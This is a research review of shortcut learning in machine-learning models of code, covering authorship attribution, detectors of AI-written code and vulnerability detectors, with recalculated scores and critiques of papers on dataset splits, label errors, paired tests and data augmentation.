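Teachers want to know whether a submission matches the student's earlier work, particularly now that AI can complete assignments. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) tested whether the methods that work on contest data also work on coursework. They trained CodeBERT separately on each dataset and tested it only on tasks missing from each author's training examples. The coursework came from one technical university and formed two datasets, one of fixed assignments and one of projects that students designed themselves.

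| Data | Authors | Right author ranked first | Right author in top ten | Ranked first by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests, most active participants | 10 | 92.6% | 100% | 10% |
| Contests, most active participants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 88.2% | 0.10% |
| 2022 contest, ten solutions each | 636 | 27.9% | 51.2% | 0.16% |
| 2018 contest, ten solutions each | 1,000 | 11.3% | 36.5% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, fixed assignments | 690 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.14% |
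| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.84% | 0.12% |

The method was useless on coursework, but the table exaggerates the contrast with contest code. The students had submitted only three or four programs each, and even contest participants were hard to identify from ten programs.

The students' training data may have been smaller still. A score of 0.06% corresponds to one right answer in roughly 1,540 to 1,820 attempts. The open-project set has only 2,487 submissions, which leaves about one per student for training, unless the researchers split submissions into several samples. No method could be expected to learn much about a person's habits from one program. The score is below chance, but the difference is not meaningful because guessing would give only about two right answers instead of one.

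Other comparisons in the paper are fairer. With 100 authors in each case, a smaller network that reads code character by character correctly attributed 94.8% of contest solutions and 17.6% of coursework submissions. More code per author also helped far less on coursework. Going from five to thirteen solutions per author raised accuracy on contest data from 53.5% to 93.7%, while going from five to fifteen files raised accuracy on coursework only from 4.3% to 7.8%. The shortage of code therefore explains only part of the lower accuracy on coursework.

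Yemets and Horváth suggest several others, which they did not test separately. Beginners' habits are still forming. Students work from the same examples and starter code, and some submit work that is not entirely their own, which makes the labels on that work wrong. The results also varied between courses. In a Python course with 500 students, the best model was right 37% of the time.

Templates may also account for some of the gap. The researchers removed comments that might contain names, but they do not report removing unused code from the contest solutions. CodeBERT received only the first 512 tokens of each file, and contest templates usually appear at the top. If the contest scores depend heavily on templates, they overstate how well the method recognises style, even among contestants.

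### Surface cues to AI-written code

Telling AI-written code from human code is a form of authorship attribution with two candidates, each representing many writers. Simple measurements can do it well. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) described each program by features such as average indentation, the share of blank lines and comments, the length and style of names, and nesting depth. A random forest trained on these features had an F1 score of 97.1% on 100,000 test programs, compared with 96.5% for a classifier that used CodeBERT's representation of the code. The features that mattered most were leading spaces, leading tabs and the share of blank lines.

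Nirob and colleagues expect the CodeBERT version to hold up better on unfamiliar code, but they could not check this because their training and test programs came from the same benchmark. The benchmark comes from *Droid*, in which Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected over a million samples in seven languages, with code from 43 models. They found that existing detectors did badly on languages and kinds of code they had not been trained on. Most detectors also failed on code from models told to write like a human or tuned towards human code.

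Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended the collection to two million samples, 77 models and nine languages in *AICD Bench*. For one task they trained a range of detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on two new domains, research code and general-purpose software. The scores are macro F1, the mean of the two classes' F1 scores, averaged over the detectors.

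| Test code | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Same languages, same domain | 0.63 |
| New languages, same domain | 0.42 |
| Same languages, new domains | 0.20 |
| New languages, new domains | 0.21 |

A new domain lowered the detectors' scores more than a new language did. Over the whole test set, random guessing scored 0.46, higher than any trained detector. The best trained detector, a simple classifier based on weighted word counts, scored 0.43, and the best neural detector scored 0.34.

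Several detectors scored below guessing because they gave every program the same label. Such a detector has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for the class it chooses, where *p* is that class's share of the data, and zero for the other, so its macro F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*). Always choosing the more common class scored 0.438, so that class made up 78% of the test set. Always choosing the rarer class would score 0.22/1.22, or 0.180, which is exactly what these detectors scored. Some human programs fooled every detector, so these detectors must have labelled everything "AI-written".

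An attribution method showed that the neural detectors gave too much weight to marks of competitive programming, such as `#define` lines and `class Solution`. Explanatory comments often led them to misclassify human code as AI-written. This mistake makes sense for a detector trained on contest solutions and applied to research code, because people rarely comment contest solutions but often comment research code heavily.

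Comments had the opposite effect on another detector. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained UniXcoder on a similar task, with measures to make it less dependent on surface cues. Its macro F1 was 0.993 on familiar kinds of code and 0.845 on a test set with new languages and domains, where it labelled 24% of the human programs as machine-written. In their examples, the detector labelled a person's concise, uncommented function as machine-written, and a GPT-4 function with a comment on almost every step as human-written. Two examples can't establish a rule, but a cue that one detector treats as a sign of AI and another treats as a sign of a human author is unlikely to be a lasting mark of AI.

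### One answer for everything

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports a similar collapse in two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer. The test had 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven code generators. Both detectors labelled nearly every program AI-written. Against each generator separately, both had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of zero.

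The score is zero because Djire treated human-written code as the positive class. If the positive class had been AI-written code, the same answers would have scored about 67%, which looks respectable even though the detector cannot tell the two apart.

Djire argues that detectors go out of date as new generators replace the ones they were built to recognise. This doesn't explain GPT-Sniffer's failure very well. Its developers trained it on code from ChatGPT, as Orel and colleagues describe in *Droid*, and ChatGPT was one of the seven generators in the test. But its human training examples were functions from open-source projects, whereas the test used solutions to set problems. This change of domain may matter more than the generator's age. The test was also very small, and all seven comparisons used the same 18 human programs.

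General-purpose language models did better in some cases. Without guidance, GPT-5-mini had F1 scores of 75% to 95% depending on the generator, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 43% to 64%. Telling a model which cues to consider had mixed effects. When Djire told GPT-5-mini to consider names, comments and the program's apparent purpose first, its scores fell to between 25% and 40%. Llama 3.1 had called almost everything AI-written, but it reached 79% on one generator when told to look at structure and formatting.

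### Do risky habits cluster?

Coding style might be useful evidence for a vulnerability detector, even though style isn't what it is meant to detect. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* sums up the idea as "risky habits cluster", meaning that a developer who is careless with buffers in one function may be careless with them in the next. The article is about VulStyle, a detector that Biringa, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built on the hypothesis that certain style patterns are associated with a higher risk of flaws.

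VulStyle is a transformer, like CodeBERT. It first learned to fill in hidden tokens in 4.9 million functions. For C and C++, the input also included the inner nodes of the syntax tree. Biringa and colleagues then trained it to detect vulnerabilities from a function's text and a list of style features.

These features are types of syntax node (statements, expressions, declarations and data types) rather than spaces or line breaks. For `store_name`, they would include a fixed-size array, a pointer and a return statement, and the repair would add an `if` statement. Some of VulStyle's "style" is therefore a rough description of what the code does, and could be legitimate evidence of a flaw regardless of who wrote the code.

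| Dataset | CodeBERT (F1) | UniXcoder (F1) | VulStyle (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 83.8% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Devign | 56.9% | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| ReVeal | 42.3% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| DiverseVul | 28.6% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| VulDeePecker | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The paper gives VulStyle's F1 score on VulDeePecker as 97.8%, but that figure is its precision. The F1 score calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers is 93.6%, hardly better than the other two models' scores.

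The gain on Devign is doubtful too. VulStyle's accuracy there was 65.4%, against 65.2% for UniXcoder. Its F1 score was higher because it flagged more functions, and flagging every function in the test set would have given an F1 score of 63.0%.

That leaves Big-Vul as the main evidence, and the audit of its labels suggested that even a perfect detector would score only about 56% on it. To see what style contributed, Biringa and colleagues trained versions of their model with parts removed. Without syntax nodes or style features, the F1 score was 47%. Adding syntax nodes alone raised it to 59%, style features alone to 61%, and both to 95%. But CodeBERT, which has neither, scored 84% on the same data. The version without them must therefore have had some other weakness, which makes its score a poor baseline for judging what style adds.

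The tests do not rule out project identity as an explanation either. Biringa and colleagues used each dataset's standard split, or a random one if there was none, and did not hold out whole projects for testing. Projects differ in the constructs they use as well as in their names, so the style features could help a model recognise a project with many recorded flaws. In Big-Vul, flawed and safe functions mostly come from the same files, so some other artifact is a more likely explanation there.

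Testing on unseen projects would show whether project identity matters, but not that risky habits cluster by author. To show that, researchers would need to know who wrote each function and check whether the same people made similar mistakes in a different project. VulStyle's data, as used in these experiments, do not identify who wrote each function.

Biringa and colleagues also argue that attackers would find VulStyle hard to evade, since they would have to change tokens, structure and style together, but leave testing this for future work. They acknowledge that the style signal breaks down in automatically formatted or machine-generated code, a growing problem for any detector that depends on personal coding habits.

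### A criterion for style

As Arp and colleagues point out, a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for. One can make this more precise by comparing how often a stylistic feature *s* occurs in the two classes, separately for each setting *e* (a project, a contest or a type of software):

L(*s*, *e*) = P(*s* | *y* = 1, *e*) / P(*s* | *y* = 0, *e*)

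A ratio above 1 makes the feature evidence for label 1, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against. Style can serve as a core feature if the ratio stays clearly on the same side of 1 in every setting where people will use the model. If the ratio reaches or crosses 1 in any of them, a model that relies on the feature has learned a shortcut. When other core features are available, the comparison should be between programs that share them, because style may add nothing once those are known.

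Suppose that 60% of AI-written contest solutions contain explanatory comments, compared with 20% of human ones. The ratio is 3, and if the two classes are equally common, a solution with comments has a 75% probability of being AI-written. Now suppose that 60% of AI-written research code has such comments, compared with 90% of human research code. The ratio is 0.67 and the probability is 40%. Comments are now evidence of human authorship, even though the AI uses them at the same rate, because humans comment their research code more often than their contest solutions.

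The ratio is more useful here than the probability of the label, because that probability would change in every setting if AI-written code became twice as common, even if comments stayed just as informative.

Under this criterion, whether a cue is good evidence of authorship depends on the use. An unused `gcd` function is good evidence for recognising a participant in the next round of the same contest, but it is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise that person's code at work, where they have no reason to paste it in. Similarly, vocabulary specific to one part of IntelliJ IDEA stops being good evidence once a developer moves to another part. The 22% accuracy across distant folders suggests that some habits meet the criterion, though they identify people far less reliably than one would expect from the contest scores.

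Whitespace and comments do not work as general signs of AI-written code, because detectors performed badly in new domains. They might work in a narrower setting, such as one course with similar assignments and a known set of AI tools. Teachers would have to measure the ratio again whenever the assignments or tools changed, and a student could still change the whitespace with a formatter.

Layout is unreliable evidence of vulnerabilities, as LineVul's drop in performance on reformatted code showed, and project-specific names are unreliable in new projects. A habit of copying data without checking its length is good evidence because the habit is itself the flaw. A developer's other habits could at most help reviewers decide whose code to read first, and only if those habits were also linked to flaws in new projects. Like a function's name, they could not show whether someone has repaired a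 particular flaw.

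## What happens to the scores when the shortcut is missing?

Researchers usually test a code classifier on a random part of its own dataset. If 90% of the flawed functions in the dataset come from one project, about the same share will in both the training and test data, so a model's score won't suffer if it relies on that project's habits. Measuring how much of a score comes from a shortcut requires test data in which the shortcut doesn't work.

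### What each split removes

| Test data | What the model can no longer use | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same dataset | Nothing | Every artifact, and copies of training functions |
| The same, without duplicates | Answers remembered from exact copies | Project habits and artifacts of the whole dataset |
| New projects | Project-specific names and style | Artifacts that all projects in the dataset share |
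| Later code | Code and repairs from the future | Habits of projects with code on both sides of the date |
| Another dataset | Artifacts of the first dataset's collection | Artifacts that both datasets share |

In the experiment on project-specific names, CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 64% when it was tested on unseen projects. LineVul still had an F1 score of 71% on unseen projects, probably because it could recognize the flawed functions in every project by their missing indentation.

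Duplicates matter because programmers copy code, and a model can get a test function right from memory if the same function is in its training data. Allamanis drew attention to this in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2019). In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) searched the usual splits of four datasets for flawed test functions with an exact copy in the training data. The share with a copy was 18.9% in CVEfixes (another collection based on patches), 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's makers had already removed duplicates, but their method missed copies that differed only in spacing.

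Exact copies cannot explain most of LineVul's score on Big-Vul, where it found 86% of the flaws, but near-copies are harder to count. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions with one commit, and a random split spreads those functions across the training and test data. A random split can also put a fixed function in the training data and its older, flawed version in the test data. Splitting by date and keeping each commit together prevents both problems.

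### From Big-Vul to other datasets

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. Besides Juliet, Devign and Big-Vul, they used ICVul, a newer collection of 15,396 functions from security patches with extra checks on the labels. These are LineVul's F1 scores:

| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | Big-Vul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
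| Juliet | 94.5% | 54.0% | 10.7% | 51.2% |
| Devign | 53.1% | 60.1% | 9.3% | 55.9% |
| Big-Vul | 0% | 1.9% | 91.0% | 13.1% |
| ICVul | 31.3% | 58.3% | 11.8% | 51.7% |
| Flagging everything | 54% | 63% | 11% | 56% |

The last row, calculated from the published results, gives the score for labelling every function vulnerable. LineVul never clearly beat that score on datasets it wasn't trained on. For example, the version trained on Devign flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions in ICVul, but also nearly all the non-vulnerable ones.

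The version trained on Big-Vul had the opposite problem. It found 1% of the flaws in Devign and none in Juliet. (Its score of 91.0% within Big-Vul is identical to the one LineVul's developers published, so it may be their figure and not a new measurement.)

A detector that treated ordinary indentation as a sign of safety would behave like this. But ReVeal, a graph network that receives no indentation, also failed. Trained on Big-Vul, it found 35% of the flaws there and less than 1% in each of the other datasets. Only 6% of Big-Vul's functions are flawed, compared with 37% to 46% in the others, so detectors trained on it may raise too few alarms elsewhere. The datasets also differ in their projects, labelling and types of flaw, and Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge they cannot separate these causes.

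The researchers also tested the detectors on 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, after the training datasets were complete. When trained on Big-Vul, LineVul had an F1 score of 6.9%. It flagged at least one flawed function for 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities but for none of the Linux ones. This difference would be easier to explain if the detector responded to each project's typical code than if it recognised flaws. The paper does not report the false alarms for each project, which would help to settle the question.

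### Scanning whole projects

In practice, a detector has to scan whole projects, where flaws are much rarer than in most research datasets. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called Real-Vul to reproduce this. It contains the flawed functions of ten projects from Big-Vul, divided by date of repair, and all the other functions in those projects. The test set has 1,110 flawed functions and 913,249 others, or about one flawed function in every 800.

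LineVul, trained on Big-Vul in the usual way, had an F1 score of 90% on Big-Vul and 2% on Real-Vul. Recall rose from 84% to 90%, but precision fell from 96% to 1%.

The rarity of flaws explains about half of this drop. LineVul's scores on Big-Vul imply that it raised false alarms on about 0.2% of the sound functions. At the same rates, it would have raised about 930 correct alarms and 1,900 false ones on Real-Vul, for an F1 score of 47%. The rest came from a much higher false alarm rate on Real-Vul, roughly 12%.

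The rise in recall probably reflects overlap between the training and test data, not better detection. Real-Vul's flawed functions come from Big-Vul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of Big-Vul. So its training data probably included most of the flawed test functions, and the paper describes no step to remove them.

The published figures also conflict. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random flawed function a higher score than a random sound one, fell from 85% to 58%. But a detector with 90% recall and false alarms on 12% of sound functions must have an AUC of at least 0.90 × 0.88, or 79%. The study shows that a score on Big-Vul is a poor guide to performance on whole projects, but it is only weak evidence of why.

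Chakraborty and colleagues suspected that LineVul relied too much on particular tokens. They used an attribution method to list the tokens that pushed it towards "vulnerable", then compared how often these appeared in false and correct alarms. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Retraining LineVul on Real-Vul's own mix of functions did not help, because the model then labelled every function as not vulnerable. It reached an F1 score of 20% when the training data had equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions.

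### Stricter labels and newer code

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to correct several faults in earlier vulnerability datasets. They labelled a function vulnerable only if a security commit changed no other function, or if the description in the National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. In samples they checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right, compared with 25% in an earlier check of Big-Vul. They also removed copies that differed only in spacing, kept each commit's functions in the same split and tested on the newest tenth of the data.

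The table gives F1 scores, followed by the share of flaws that each detector found when its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of functions without flaws. StarCoder2 is a 7-billion-parameter language model for code.

| Detector | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% / 30.9% | 3.1% / 3.2% | 18.1% / 10.4% |
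| UniXcoder | 65.5% / 37.7% | 1.9% / 4.9% | 21.4% / 10.8% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% / 18.2% | 4.5% / 4.5% | 20.9% / 11.2% |

The second measure fell too, even though it does not depend on how common flaws are, so their rarity can't explain the whole drop. Ding and colleagues also tried penalising UniXcoder more heavily for missed flaws during training, but it still missed around 90% of them at the 0.5% limit.

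Missing indentation is probably not the main cause of the drop, because these detectors started at 63–68%, not at LineVul's 91%. The other possible causes are better labels, fewer copies and newer code, which all changed together. Retraining on PrimeVul reversed only part of the drop.

### Flawed functions and their repairs

In a paired test, a model that has learned only that functions like `store_name` are often flawed will also flag the repaired version, because that version still copies a client's data into a fixed buffer. A detector that uses only features the repair leaves unchanged will flag repaired functions as often as flawed ones. The gap between these two rates therefore shows how much the detector responds to repairs. A perfect detector has a gap of 100 percentage points, and guessing gives zero.

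Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used this idea to test five open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They collected 24,747 flawed C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes and used them in two datasets. V2P adds 19,418 repaired versions of these functions, and V2N adds 19,418 unrelated functions without flaws. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on both. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the published results.

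| Trained with | Tested with | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Unrelated functions | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 |
| Unrelated functions | Repaired versions | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| Repaired versions | Unrelated functions | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.5 |

The F1 scores only partly show this failure. They were 78% to 84% in the first row and 72% to 73% in the second, but flagging every function in the second test would also have scored about 73%. In the third row they were 59% to 68%. The models identify what kind of function they are given but not whether it is flawed, a problem Huang and colleagues call the "Semantic Trap".

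The second row probably exaggerates the problem. Both datasets contain the same flawed functions, yet the models flagged 83% of them in one test and 97% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, most of the flawed functions in the second test had already appeared in training with the label "vulnerable". The models may then have memorized these functions and flagged the repaired versions because they were nearly identical.

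That problem does not affect the third row, where training and test data came from the same split. Even after training on pairs, the models responded only weakly to repairs. The fourth row suggests that they did not learn to recognise flaws, because that would also have helped them separate flawed functions from unrelated sound ones. They may have learned signs of a recent repair, such as extra checks, which many sound functions lack.

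The models did somewhat better when the repair changed more of the code. On a version of the data with only complete pairs, Qwen3-8B was right 54% of the time when the original and repaired code were almost identical and 64% of the time when they differed most. Huang and colleagues point out that small changes are harder for anyone to judge.

They also edited the test functions in seven ways: giving parameters random names, giving functions random names, and adding unreachable code, comments, extra spaces, extra line breaks or an unused function. These edits lowered F1 scores by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Names and layout therefore had some influence, but most of the models' success on unrelated functions must have come from something the edits preserve, such as the operations a function performs.

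### Does reasoning help on pairs?

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to explain their answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations and was given the correct label and the developer's description of the repair. After this training, the seven edits lowered F1 scores by at most about one point. Models trained with unrelated functions flagged 56% of repaired versions, down from 95%.

The researchers conclude that reasoning reduces the reliance on surface patterns. But these models also flagged only 60% of the flawed functions instead of 97%, so the gap rose only from 2.7 to 4.5 points. They mostly flagged fewer functions and were hardly better at choosing which ones to flag. Huang and colleagues doubt that larger models would avoid the problem, but they did not test any.

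Earlier paired tests had similar results. On PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, StarCoder2 labelled both versions sound in 88% of pairs and got both right in 2%. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got both right in 13%, compared with 23% for random guessing. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, which usually gave both versions the same label, whereas random guesses differ within a pair half the time. GPT-4's answers differed in 120 pairs and were right in 73 of them, so it responded to some repairs but not to most.

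On the 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium, no model Lu and Lagaisse tested got both versions right more than 6% of the time. The models included four open language models with 16 to 32 billion parameters, two of them specialised for code. All four dated from before May 2025, and the researchers limited them to short answers. The models in all these tests are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results do not show how the newer models would do on pairs.

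### Rescoring detectors with corrected labels

Correcting the labels is another way to remove a shortcut. A detector that has learned to recognise functions changed by security commits should score lower once the functions without flaws lose their "vulnerable" labels. Zhang and Chen (2026) made this test possible in *VulValidate* by checking all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul.

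An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuilt each old program and tried to trigger the flaw before and after the repair. It confirmed a label only if running the code revealed a defect it could trace to the labelled function. It rejected a label only if it ran the disputed code under attack without causing a fault there and could explain from the source code why the function did not cause the flaw.

| Result | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
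|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% |
| Rejected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| Undecided or not tested | 16.1% | 6.3% | 33.7% |

The two researchers reviewed 581 of these decisions without knowing what the agent had concluded, and their reviews supported at least 90% of the decisions in every group. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues' manual audit on 77% of the Big-Vul functions that both had reached a decision on, the same rate at which two human audits had agreed with each other.

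Zhang and Chen then rescored five detectors without retraining them. F1 fell for all five on both datasets, by 4 to 27 points on Big-Vul and 5 to 9 points on DiverseVul. LineVul's F1 on Big-Vul fell from 85.5% to 59.4%. LineVul still found about 82% of the flaws, but its precision dropped from 91% to 47%.

The published scores also suggest that LineVul had learned to flag rejected functions nearly as often as confirmed flaws. For every 100 confirmed flaws in the test set, it raised about 175 alarms with the rejected functions included and 108 without them, so about 67 alarms were on rejected functions. The accuracy figures imply roughly 80 to 90 rejected functions per 100 confirmed flaws, which means LineVul flagged about four fifths of them. It flagged less than 1% of the functions labelled sound from the start.

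LineVul had therefore learned to recognise functions with the old label, whether or not they were flawed. Missing indentation could have caused this, since the preprocessing error affected every function labelled vulnerable.

Retraining on the corrected labels raised LineVul's F1 score from 59.4% to 66.5%. By the same calculation, the retrained model flagged only about one in six of the rejected functions, but it found 66% of the confirmed flaws, down from 82%. On each dataset, four of the five detectors improved with retraining. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

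The rejected functions explain little of the drop on DiverseVul. LineVul scored 31.5% there on the original labels and 22.6% on the corrected ones, and leaving out the rejected functions raised the corrected score only to 23.1%. Zhang and Chen also removed functions they could not decide on, which left fewer flawed functions among a similar number of sound ones, and this is enough to lower precision.

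### Telling shortcuts from other causes

The tests on other datasets, whole projects and newer code change too much at once to isolate the effect of a shortcut. For example, new kinds of flaw could lower a detector's score in any of them. New kinds of flaw cannot explain LineVul's alarms on the rejected Big-Vul functions, because the detector and its training data stayed the same. Class imbalance also cannot explain why LineVul flagged four fifths of those functions but hardly any other sound ones.

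Wrong labels are a more serious objection to the paired tests. If a function never had a flaw, a detector that marks both versions as sound is right but loses a point. But even if only 56% of the labels were right, as in DiverseVul, a perfect detector would have a gap of 56 points, while the models trained on pairs averaged 9.5. Wrong labels could still explain part of the failure, because they may have made the task harder to learn during training.

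Missing context is a weaker explanation for models' failure to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, because both versions have the same callers and the repair makes a flaw less likely whatever those callers do. A fairer test would have the model choose which version is more likely to be vulnerable, which it could do without being certain about either.

The experiment that reformatted only the test functions is still the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because the reformatting could not affect whether the functions were vulnerable. A model that relies on formatting is also weak protection against a hostile author, who can freely reformat the code.

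## Can the dependence on shortcuts be trained or cleaned away?

Researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on shortcuts by removing a cue from the code, varying it during training so that it stops predicting the label, or averaging out its influence on each prediction.

| Repair | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue | Every function gets the same kind of placeholder names or the same layout | Any useful information in the cue | Other artifacts remain |
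| Varying the cue | The model trains on edited functions with unchanged labels | More training, and sometimes a lower score on ordinary code | It protects mostly against the edits used in training |
| Averaging over the cue | The model combines a function with names from many others and averages the predictions | Extra training, and many predictions per function | Someone has to identify the cue first |

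### Removing names and layout

Removing a cue is easy, and works best when the cue carries no useful information. Layout in C carries almost none, and giving all training functions the same layout improved LineVul's performance on restyled code by about ten points. Names are harder to remove without losing useful information. When Compton and colleagues retrained code2vec on random names, it recovered only about half of its lost performance.

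A scheme that replaces names with placeholders also has to keep the names of library functions such as `memcpy`. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) suspect that SySeVR, a detector that replaces names before it processes the code, mistakenly replaces some of these names too. They suggest replacing only the names of functions the programmer defined.

Placeholders also leave other artifacts in place. VulDeePecker's preprocessing hid variable names and numbers, yet a simple model could still predict nearly all the labels from three-token fragments. Das and colleagues trained two graph networks that also use placeholder names, ReVeal and DeepWukong, on SARD. They then added the line `if(0==1) return;` to the start of every function. The condition is never true, so the line does nothing, but ReVeal's recall fell by 21 percentage points and DeepWukong's by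 29.

A likely reason is that flaws in SARD are often repaired by adding an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`. Das and colleagues found this kind of repair in 326 files, so the detectors may have learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a repair. A third graph network, DeepDFA, hardly changed, because it only tracks how values pass between variables, which the extra line does not affect.

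### Training on edited functions

One can vary a cue instead of removing it. If a model sees flawed and sound functions under many different names, the names should stop predicting the label. Risse and Böhme (2023) examined in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* whether this teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features in general or only the varied ones.

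They used 11 semantics-preserving transformations. Some rename the parameters or the function, reorder the parameters, or move the body into a separate function. Others add or remove comments, or add whitespace, unreachable code or a call to a useless function. One copies code from the training set into a comment, and another applies a random choice from the other ten. For a transformation *k* of the training data and *j* of the test data, the first of their two algorithms computes

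effect(*k*, *j*) = score(trained on *k*, tested on *j*) − score(trained and tested on the original code)

It then averages the effect separately for cases where *k* and *j* are the same and where they differ. Risse and Böhme ran it on six small language models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. The models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the original Devign data and an F1 score of 87.2% on VulDeePecker's data. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

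| Training data | Test data | Devign (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Transformed | Same transformation | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Transformed | Different transformation | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training models on one transformation restored most of the performance they had lost under it, but they did slightly worse on the other transformations than models with ordinary training. Testing only on the transformation used in training would have made the problem look nearly solved.

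The average drop on Devign is small, partly because the models' accuracy was already low. About 54% of the functions are not vulnerable, so always answering "not vulnerable" would be right nearly as often as some of the models. Some transformations had much larger effects. Adding a call to a useless function lowered one model's accuracy by 18 points, and putting training code in a comment lowered another's by 11.5. Random renaming lowered accuracy by only about one point or less.

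Training on varied transformations helped more. The models recovered part of the lost accuracy when each training function received a transformation chosen at random from all except the one used for testing. Risse and Böhme had expected this because several of their transformations resemble each other, so the models may have trained on something close to the test transformation.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, are more optimistic. They generated 3.2 million new functions from 188,636 functions in Big-Vul by rewriting them in ways that programmers might naturally choose, such as splitting a long expression or turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. Training on the new functions raised accuracy by up to 10.1% and F1 by up to 23.6%, depending on the model.

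These results are compatible with Risse and Böhme's, because more varied examples can improve a model's score without making it less dependent on the dataset's artifacts. For example, such rewriting leaves project-specific names in place, and every copy of a wrongly labelled function keeps the wrong label.

### VulnPatchPairs

Risse and Böhme's second algorithm tests whether a detector responds to the flaw itself. They retrieved the repaired version of every flawed function in Devign to build VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. They trained the six models separately on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows average accuracy, with the range over the models in brackets.

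| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% (63–69%) | 43.4% (29–53%) |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% (55–58%) | 59.8% (57–62%) |

The best of the six models trained on Devign reached 52.7% accuracy on VulnPatchPairs, where random guessing would get 50%. Three of the six were clearly below 50%.

CodeBERT was right only 29% of the time when distinguishing flawed functions from repaired ones. Reversing all its answers would give 71%, so it did respond to the repairs, but in the wrong direction. Risse and Böhme's conclusion that the models cannot distinguish the two is therefore not quite accurate for CodeBERT.

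Training on the pairs helped somewhat with other pairs but not with ordinary data. On Devign, the models were right 56% of the time, hardly better than the 54% from always answering "not vulnerable".

### Training on obfuscated code

Obfuscation changes many cues at once, for example by renaming identifiers, adding useless statements and altering control flow. A model that can handle obfuscated code should therefore depend less on any one of these cues.

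Training on obfuscated programs helps models handle other obfuscated programs. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) tested this on a model that translates machine code back into source code. One pass through an obfuscated training set raised the share of programs the model translated correctly from 58.1% to 77.1%. The gain was smallest for a type of obfuscation that leaves the control flow unchanged.

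Even when training on altered code helps, it can make a model worse at handling ordinary code. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), further training on altered functions lowered a detector's recall on ordinary flawed functions by 6.3 percentage points and made it more sensitive to changed variable names. This resembles Risse and Böhme's finding that training on one kind of edit can weaken a model against another.

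Models may avoid this loss of performance on ordinary code if they also keep training on it. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) used about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated code in seven languages to pretrain models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which improved on a broad range of coding tasks. Mixed training in Face/Off also barely reduced performance on ordinary code, though it gave little protection against misleading names.

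Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and have it restore obfuscated code to a readable form before the main task. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tried this with seven language models translating short programs into Python. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the original programs correctly, 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, and 86.8% of the obfuscated ones when it restored them first. Six of the seven models did worse on restored code than on obfuscated code.

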